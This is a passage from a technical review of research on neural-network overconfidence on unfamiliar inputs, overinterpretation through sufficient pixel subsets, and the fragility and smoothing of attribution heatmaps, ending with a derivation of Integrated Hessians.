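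$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at a distance of 2.64 or more. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' results on noise, but their difficulty in training deeper RBF networks means that the theorem doesn't offer a practical replacement for ReLU networks.

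### Images and shortened questions

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested the same construction on images anyway, multiplying uniform noise by larger and larger factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. When they clipped the scaled images back to the range from 0 to 1, at least 98.7% of them still got a confidence above 95% on every dataset. At CIFAR-10's median factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, which leaves a nearly white image with some darker specks. The networks are therefore also overconfident on noise with valid pixel values, which the theorem doesn't predict.

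The theorem is less informative about text, because each word has a fixed embedding and deleting words doesn't make the remaining embeddings larger. Distance from the training data, in the theorem's sense, therefore can't explain why Feng and colleagues' models stayed confident on shortened questions.

### Training on noise

One remedy is to train for low confidence on noise, much as Feng and colleagues trained for high entropy on reduced questions. Hein and colleagues' simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss $L_{CE}$:

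$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a noise image, and the penalty is lowest when the network assigns every class the same probability. Half of each training batch was noise. Hein and colleagues made it by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

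ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) searches near each noise image for the image that the model is most confident about, and uses that image instead. The search takes 40 gradient steps and may change each pixel by at most 0.3. Feng and colleagues' entropy training likewise needed the particular fragments that the model was confident about.

The table gives average confidence for three versions of a CIFAR-10 network. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

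| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA removed the over-confidence on noise, but a search could still find images near the noise that the network classified with high confidence. ACET largely fixed this, and its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the other two. It also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which were not used in training. Neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100 photographs, so training a network to be less confident on noise doesn't help it detect objects from outside its ten classes.

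ACET networks are ReLU networks, so the theorem still applies to them. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues concluded that only changing the architecture could remove the problem.

### Models with guarantees

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, made such a change. They kept the ReLU classifier but combined it with two estimates of how common an input is: $p_{in}(x)$ among the training images and $p_{out}(x)$ among unrelated images. With $M$ classes and softmax probabilities $s_y(x)$, the prediction becomes

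$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\, s_y(x) + \lambda\, p_{out}(x)/M}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda\, p_{out}(x)}$$

Both estimates are sums of Gaussian bumps, and the bumps in $p_{out}$ are wider. Far from the data, $p_{in}$ therefore falls much faster than $p_{out}$, and the prediction approaches $1/M$ for every class. For example, with two classes and one input dimension, each estimate could be a single bump centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for $p_{in}$ and 2 for $p_{out}$. Even if the softmax always gives one class a probability of 1, the combined confidence with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.83 at the centre and 0.50 at a distance of 4. With many dimensions, confidence usually drops much less near the data, because $p_{in}$ exceeds $p_{out}$ there by a far larger factor.

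The same formula gives an upper limit on confidence over a whole neighbourhood of an image. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and found the largest neighbourhood around each in which their model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform level, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched these neighbourhoods for images on which other models were more confident than they typically were on real images. The search succeeded every time on all five datasets, both for an ordinary network and for one trained with outlier exposure, a method that trains for uniform confidence on a large collection of unrelated images. For ACET, it succeeded for 3.0% of the noise images on SVHN, 3.5% on CIFAR-100 and none on the other three datasets.

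This comparison favours Meinke and Hein's model, because they chose neighbourhoods where they had already proved that it would pass. But it shows that low confidence on a sample of noise is weak evidence of low confidence on the images around it. The guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-100, where the test error was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for an ordinary network. It also did little for more realistic inputs, with an AUROC of 80.2% for telling CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary network.

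Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoided density estimates by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. If $G(x)$ is the list of features that enters the last layer, an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of these features, whereas the extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights:

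$$z_{extra} = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b$$

As the features grow, the squares eventually exceed every ordinary logit. Rashid and colleagues multiplied noise by 10,000 and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of this noise, and networks with the extra class accepted none. Training the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images also helped with realistic inputs. The share of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network accepted, averaged over six other datasets, fell from 51.1% to 6.0%, but an extra class without the squares did about as well, at 5.7%. The squares matter only for very distant inputs, where the version without them gave erratic results.

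Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead treated the weights of the last layer as uncertain. Ordinary training gives each weight one value. They used a Gaussian distribution around the trained values and averaged the predictions over it. With two classes, an average logit gap of $m$ and a variance of $s^2$, the confidence is approximately that of a gap of

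$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}$$

Scaling up the features increases both $m$ and $s$ in proportion, so the adjusted gap levels off. The approximation never changes which of the two classes the network predicts.

The next table shows the probability that each of these methods gives to the class the ordinary network predicts, using the two-class example with a logit gap of 0.5a. With the extra class, the logits are 0.5a, 0 and 0.05a² − 5. For the Bayesian layer, the standard deviation of the gap is also 0.5a.

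| Method | a = 2 | a = 10 | a = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Extra class | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The Bayesian limit is below 1 but not necessarily low, because it depends on the size and uncertainty of the weights. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments with two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 was 98.9% for an ordinary network, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian layer also lowered confidence on real images from 96.3% to 76.4%.

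Their theorem covers only two classes, and the results with ten classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for MNIST. Treating the weights in every layer as uncertain lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but took much more computation.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Networks often become less confident as inputs get stranger. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar data such as corrupted photographs, sketches and reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar the data were, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish them from the training data. The easier they were to distinguish, the closer the models' predictions tended to be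 to the "optimal constant solution", which is the best single prediction for a model that can't see its input. For a classification model, this is the share of each class in the training labels, so with ten equally common classes it is 0.1 for each.

Kang and colleagues found a likely mechanism. The weight matrices in later layers respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training images tend to lie along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie more outside these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the biases alone, starting at a late layer, it was close to the optimal constant solution.

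Models trained to predict a number and its variance gave larger variances on more unusual inputs, as the constant solution requires. Smaller network outputs would make any softmax less confident, but they would not explain these larger variances.

A constant guess can still be confident. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the constant solution is "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95. Kang and colleagues show that the choice of training target can make the guess safer. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to predict the reward for each action, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a model whose predictions drift towards the averages will abstain. Their model abstained more often as they added noise, whereas a standard classifier almost never did.

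They also report exceptions. Adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method had larger features than ordinary digits, and the predictions on them were further from the constant solution. When a model estimated ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant solution if the images were blurred, but away from it if they had speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

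### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that grow without limit while their content stays fixed, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content. A sketch's pixel values, for example, are no larger than a photograph's, and Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1. In the two-class example, suppose the logit gap is 5a for a photograph and 0.5a for static, because the network responds more weakly to static. At a = 1, the confidence is 0.993 on the photograph and 0.62 on the static, in line with the drift towards a constant. Multiplying the static by 10 raises its logit gap to 5 and its confidence to 0.993, as the theorem predicts.

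The drift towards a constant prediction can also be slight. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on photographs and 0.825 on noise, which is still far above the 0.1 it would have if it gave all ten classes equal probability.

Kang and colleagues' main results are also averages over datasets, so they are weak evidence about inputs that someone has searched for. The same CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.000 on the worst-case noise. Input reduction is a search too, so a model could become less confident on most question fragments and still be very confident on the ones that input reduction finds.

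### Layer normalisation and transformers

Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The activations 3a, a and −a become about 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for every positive a, so scaling them up doesn't change the result. As Rashid and colleagues point out, the logits that follow such a layer stay bounded, so confidence can't approach 1 as it does in the ReLU theorem. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, doesn't give this protection because it keeps activations in range only for the training data.

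Bounded logits can still give very high confidence. If the gap between two logits is four times the difference between the first and third normalised activations, it is about 9.8 for this input, and the confidence is 0.9999 at every scale. Layer normalisation prevents confidence from rising as the input grows, but 0.9999 is already far too high if the input is meaningless.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that when an infinitely wide network with at least one layer normalisation is trained with squared error, its expected output stays bounded however far the input is from the data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. They also fitted small networks to points on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the range of the data, the ordinary networks continued in a straight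 line, while those with layer normalisation levelled off wherever the layer was placed. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some normalised networks can fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Their results concern the size of numerical predictions, so they don't establish that a classifier's confidence will be low.

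Normalisation also lets a language model adjust its confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines "confidence neurons" in GPT-2, which add a large vector to the model's activations in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The normalisation then divides the activations by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together. If the activation vector doubles in length, the logits roughly halve, as they would at a temperature of 2, but the amount can vary between inputs. In versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, switching off the top three confidence neurons hardly changed the loss, which suggests that they could no longer affect the output. This mechanism could in principle lower confidence on nonsensical text, if training rewarded it.

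## Meaningless pixel subsets that still predict the class, 2019–2021

A network that is confident on a fragment of an ordinary input may be making an error, or it may have learned a real pattern that people don't notice. Longpre and colleagues argued for the second explanation in their study of one-word questions. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested it on photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They searched for small sets of pixels on which a classifier stays confident, then trained new networks on only those pixels to see whether they could learn the classes. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence of a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

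### Sufficient input subsets

Their search builds on *What made you do this?*, in which Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) defined a sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of features $S$ that keeps the model's confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$ when all other features are masked:

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

They mask a feature by replacing it with its average value in the dataset. Testing every possible subset would take far too long, so they use backward selection:

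1. Mask the feature whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat both steps with the remaining features. Stop when those features together no longer reach $\tau$.

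Input reduction stops as soon as the prediction changes. Backward selection continues until every feature is masked, because confidence can fall below the threshold and recover after further deletions. It can also return several subsets. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. For a review with all three words, the method returns "superb" as one subset and "not" with "bad" as another, whichever word it masks first. A search that added words one at a time could miss the pair, because neither word raises the output on its own.

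Each subset is only approximately minimal. Removing any single feature from it lowers the confidence below $\tau$, but the search may have missed a smaller subset elsewhere.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the first step takes about 525,000 runs of the network. For an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels, it would take about 4 billion. The 2020 paper therefore introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, which computes the gradient with respect to a mask $M$, where $M_i$ is 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one. For a visible pixel,

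$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_i} = -x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each pixel's score is its gradient times input, summed over the colour channels. Each round masks the 100 pixels with the lowest scores and then recomputes the gradient, so an ImageNet image takes about 900 rounds. These first-order scores can be wrong for pixels that act together, which may make the subsets larger than necessary. But the method runs the network on each subset it returns, so the subset is always sufficient for the network to predict the class.

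### Confidence on 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues applied the exhaustive search to ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, three kinds of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. On average, about 22 to 26 pixels (2.2% to 2.5% of the image) were enough for 99% confidence. They then kept the 5% of pixels that came last in each image's masking order, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to the average. The networks were almost as accurate on these subsets as on full images, and their confidence in the predicted class rose by between 0.012 and 0.035 on average.

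The preserved accuracy is weak evidence about the data, because the search selects pixels that support the network's existing prediction. The search could also cause the rise in confidence. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, one patch of an image multiplies the odds of "cat" by 9, and another patch independently divides them by 3. The correct probability of "cat" is 0.75 given both patches but 0.9 given only the first. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that selecting features for the predicted class can raise confidence in this way even when all the probabilities are exact.

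Four people also classified 100 of the images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. Their accuracy was 19.2% when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half, compared with roughly 94% for people on full images. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than this because of colour, since blue pixels could indicate an airplane, a ship or a bird.

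This comparison favours the networks, because the search selected pixels to suit them. Much of the gap between people and machines disappears when the subsets go to other networks trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 scored only 25.8% on them, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%.

Temperature scaling did not remove the effect. It cut ResNet18's calibration error from 2.5% to 1.0%, but the average subset needed for 99% confidence grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. Carter and colleagues also found examples of small, apparently meaningless subsets for a network trained to resist adversarial examples and for a vision transformer.

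On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border or outside the object, such as in the sky for a traffic light or along the plate and table for a pizza. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the pixels' locations depend partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search also favoured the edges of the image, while the exhaustive search on the same type of network did not.

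Other searches have found more recognisable subsets. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) kept or masked whole regions instead of single pixels, and the sufficient regions for cats included eyes and ears. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet models using a method whose subsets had almost always overlapped the object in earlier tests. Average subset size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image. They required only that the predicted class stay the same, at any confidence, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a similar definition. A meaningless subset therefore shows that those pixels are enough for the prediction, but not that the network ignores the object when it is visible.

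### Training new networks on the subsets

To find out whether the subsets reflect patterns in CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues extracted 5% of the pixels from every training and test image. They trained new networks on the training subsets with the correct labels and tested them on the test subsets. For comparison, they trained other networks on pixels chosen at random.

| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
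|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| 5% chosen by backward selection | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| 5% chosen at random | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

A new network could learn the classes from the subsets, which suggests that they did not only exploit the first network's peculiar reactions to masked images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain valid statistical signals, which occur in both the training and the test images. Already trained networks fail on the same subsets, they argue, because there are many such signals and each network learns to use only some of them. A subset that is enough for one network is therefore rarely enough for another.

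But a trained network selected which pixels to keep, and the selection depended on the class it had predicted. This complicates the experiment in a way that using random pixels would not.

### Whether the mask reveals the label

There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the positions of the chosen pixels alone could easily indicate one of ten classes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this happening in L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from the selection. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST with only one pixel per digit, because the selecting network had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position.

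They then trained a separate classifier on randomly masked digits, so it could not learn L2X's code. Its accuracy on the same single pixels was 11.4%, about chance. They warn that retraining a classifier on the selected pixels, as Carter and colleagues did, can teach it the code.

Backward selection isn't trained to pass information to another network, so its masks aren't optimized to encode the class. But they can still differ systematically between classes. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images from masks alone, without any pixel values. The masks came from variants of Integrated Gradients and another gradient method. The best accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images.

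They describe the leak using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a class $C$, a mask $M$ and a masked image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The term $I(x';C \mid M)$ is the information about the class that the visible pixel values add once the mask is known, and $I(M;C)$ is the information about the class in the mask itself. The term subtracted from their sum is $I(M;C \mid x')$. If every masked pixel has the same recognisable value, a network can work out the mask from the image, so the subtracted term is close to zero and does not offset the information in the mask. Carter and colleagues filled masked pixels with a constant, so the mask could reveal class information in their test.

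As a precaution, they selected pixels for the class the network predicted rather than the correct class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath show that, on average, such a selection can't reveal more about the correct label than the full image does. It can still reveal the network's prediction, which was correct for more than 90% of test images.

Carter and colleagues' tests with different architectures suggest that this happened. The table shows how accurate new networks were when trained and tested on pixel subsets that a network of the same or a different type had selected.

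| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on its own subsets | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

The new networks' accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels, although Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the subsets don't depend on one architecture. A ResNet20 reached 94.88% accuracy with the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18, compared with 92.52% with full images. Deleting pixels doesn't add information about the image, so the improvement probably came from ResNet18's choice of pixels. The new networks seem to have learned to recover the selecting network's prediction, but it isn't clear from these figures whether they used the pixels' positions or their colours.

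Random subsets provide cleaner evidence because their positions are unrelated to the label, so the accuracy of about 50% on random CIFAR-10 pixels must come from the pixels' values. On ImageNet, Inception v3 scored 71.4% when trained and tested on 10% of pixels chosen by backward selection, and 64.5% with a random 10%. When the correct class only had to be among the network's top five, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. But a random 10% of an ImageNet image is still about 8,900 pixels, which may be enough for a person to recognise the object, and Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10.

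Real patterns in the dataset therefore explain a substantial part of the accuracy on sparse pixels, but the nearly equal accuracies of 92.49% and 92.52% do not show that the selected pixel values are as informative as the full image. Carter and colleagues did not report training a network on their masks alone, which would have measured how much the pixel positions reveal about the class. Another useful test would be to apply a classifier trained on randomly masked images to their subsets. Sarpong and Commey point out that retraining also has an advantage, because it prevents the unfamiliar appearance of masked images from lowering the accuracy.

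### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two ways of reducing overinterpretation, and judged them mainly by whether the sufficient subsets grew. An ensemble of five ResNet18s, which averages the networks' logits, had larger sufficient subsets than the individual networks, and its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with their average of 95.2%. Carter and colleagues suggest that the ensemble requires evidence that works for several networks at once.

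Input dropout, which masks each pixel with a probability of 0.2 during both training and testing, also increased the size of the subsets. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.0 to 2.6 points, but raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of those images.

The accuracy gains are better evidence than the larger subsets. Temperature scaling, which leaves the learned features unchanged, also enlarged ResNet18's subsets. An ensemble or a network with dropout could likewise need more pixels just because it is less confident. It is also unclear how subset size relates to mistakes. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues found larger subsets for misclassified ImageNet images. The two studies used different search methods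 and definitions of sufficiency.

### Confidence that depends on the benchmark

A network that becomes more confident in "ship" when it detects blue pixels is using a real pattern in CIFAR-10. Its confidence can match its accuracy on test images from the same source, even if a person finds the pixels meaningless. The same pattern would mislead it about a ship in a dry dock or a blue car. Carter and colleagues give the medical example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists tended to include a ruler when they already suspected cancer, so the cue worked on the benchmark but had nothing to do with the disease. *Mask of Truth*, a study of chest X-rays and eye images, warns that such shortcuts can produce high benchmark scores and then fail in practice.

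Carter and colleagues' experiments don't directly demonstrate such a failure. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in a similar way, ResNet20 scored 84.0% with full images and 82.6% when trained and tested on 5% pixel subsets. Both scores are well below those on CIFAR-10, but the subsets remained almost as useful as full images. The new images may share many of the original dataset's accidental patterns, and the choice of pixels may again have leaked the selecting network's predictions.

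These results complicate training networks to be uncertain on fragments as a remedy. If a fragment contains a real signal, this training penalises the network for using information that helps on the benchmark. Neither performance nor calibration on a benchmark from the same source can show whether that signal is safe to use. A better test uses images in which the accidental cue is missing or points to the wrong class, such as photographs of skin cancer without rulers and harmless moles with them.

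## Measuring how pairs of features act together, from 2017

The pixels in a sufficient input subset support a prediction together, but the subset doesn't show how much one pixel's effect depends on another. This dependence can change a heatmap while the prediction stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured how large such changes can be for images.

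### Fragile heatmaps

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, classified correctly. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see, and compared the heatmaps that gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT produced before and after the change. When they moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

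That figure overstates what a viewer would notice, because random noise mostly rearranged scores locally without changing the map's overall shape. Deliberate attacks could move the whole map. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 small steps in the direction that changed the heatmap most, then chose the most altered map among the images that kept their original prediction. In one example, the importance moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

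The Hessian $H$ governs how the gradient responds to a small change $\delta$ in the input:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

For $f = x_1 x_2$, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) lowers the output only from 1 to 0.99, but it changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1). Feng and colleagues saw an equivalent effect in text, where deleting one unimportant word changed the importance of another.

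Ghorbani and colleagues argue that this fragility grows with the number of inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for adversarial examples. Consider a model with one nonlinear unit, $f = g(w \cdot x)$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, each gradient score changes by the relative amount

$$\epsilon\, \lVert w \rVert_1 \, \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

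where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all its entries are equal, this sum is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000 inputs. But the relative change is the same for every feature, so a heatmap that shows only relative importance would not change at all. The argument therefore needs at least two hidden units, whose contributions to the gradient can rise and fall separately. Ghorbani and colleagues work through such a network in an appendix. They also found CIFAR-10 heatmaps harder to alter than ImageNet ones, which fits the argument about dimension, although the two experiments used different networks.

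They don't conclude that the heatmaps are wrong. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. But each description may hold only for images extremely close to the one it explains, which limits its practical use.

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made heatmaps match a target of their choice. If $h$ is the heatmap and $f$ the network's output, they searched for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimised

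$$\lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h_{target} \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The attack gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. It was tested on a VGG-16 network, with 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

They explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient without changing the output. For $x_1 x_2$, the points with an output of 1 lie on a hyperbola. Moving along it from (1, 1) to (2, 1/2) changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (1/2, 2), so the two features' gradient components, which were equal, now differ by a factor of four.

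In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends. SoftPlus is a smooth approximation of ReLU:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to ReLU. For a SoftPlus network whose gradient doesn't come too close to zero, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction of the gradient can change between two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface by at most

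$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. They therefore recommend computing the heatmap from a copy of the network with SoftPlus units and a $\beta$ of about 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. This recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images and made new attacks harder, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing.

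The results were similar to SmoothGrad's, which averages the gradients of 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image, but smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU unit, smoothing is equivalent to averaging the gradient over a certain distribution of noise. A smoothed heatmap is therefore better read as describing the area around an image than the image itself. It is more stable, but it still gives each pixel one score, so it doesn't show which pixels interact.

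### The zero Hessian of a ReLU network

An obvious way to show interactions is to display the Hessian instead of the gradient, but in a ReLU network the Hessian is zero away from the creases. Take

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

When both features are either 0 or 1, the interaction is 1, but the Hessian is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The interaction comes entirely from the crease where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

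The attacks on heatmaps had the same problem, because they follow the gradient of the heatmap, and that gradient is a second derivative. Both research groups replaced ReLU with SoftPlus while searching for images, then tested the images on the original network.

SoftPlus spreads the crease over a narrow strip. Its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ when $z = 0$, and the area under the curve is 1 for every $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian in the example is 2.5 on the crease but only about 0.0005 at (1, 1). Besides smoothing, the method therefore has to add up the second derivative over a path that crosses the crease, because its value at the input alone can be close to zero.

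### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues developed Integrated Hessians to do this. Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$, which is itself a function of the input. They therefore applied Integrated Gradients a second time, to the score, to find how much feature $j$ contributes to the importance of feature $i$:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x))$$

For two different features, the derivation has three steps.

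1. Start from the first-order score. Let $\Delta = x - x'$ be the change from the baseline $x'$, and let $f_i$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1 f_i(x' + \alpha\Delta)\,d\alpha$$

2. Differentiate it with respect to $x_j$. The chain rule brings out a factor of $\alpha$, and $f_i$ becomes the Hessian entry $f_{ij}$:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \alpha\, f_{ij}(x' + \alpha\Delta)\,d\alpha$$

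3. Average this derivative along the path from $x'$ to $x$ and multiply by the change in $x_j$. At a fraction $t$ of the way along, $\Delta_i$ shrinks to $t\Delta_i$, which gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \Delta_i \Delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha t\, f_{ij}(x' + \alpha t\Delta)\,d\alpha\,dt$$

When $i = j$, the product rule adds a first-order term:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = \Delta_i \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 f_i\,d\alpha\,dt + \Delta_i^2 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha t\, f_{ii}\,d\alpha\,dt$$

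with the derivatives again taken at $x' + \alpha t\Delta$.

The result is a symmetric matrix. Its row $i$ sums to the Integrated Gradients score of feature $i$, and the whole matrix sums to the change in output:

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness. They interpret a diagonal entry as the feature's main effect, the part of its score left after subtracting its interactions.

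For ReLU networks, they replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, without retraining. The entries then add up to the change in the smoothed network's output, which can differ slightly from the change in the original's. They approximate the integrals with a sum over a grid of points, usually about 50 and always fewer than 300. For a one-layer network, the number of points sufficient for a given accuracy grows with $\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ cuts it to a quarter. But a smaller $\beta$ also makes the smoothed network less like the one that makes the predictions. At $z = 0$, for example, ReLU outputs 0, while SoftPlus outputs 0.07 with $\beta = 10$ and 0.69 with $\beta = 1$.

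### XOR and the product

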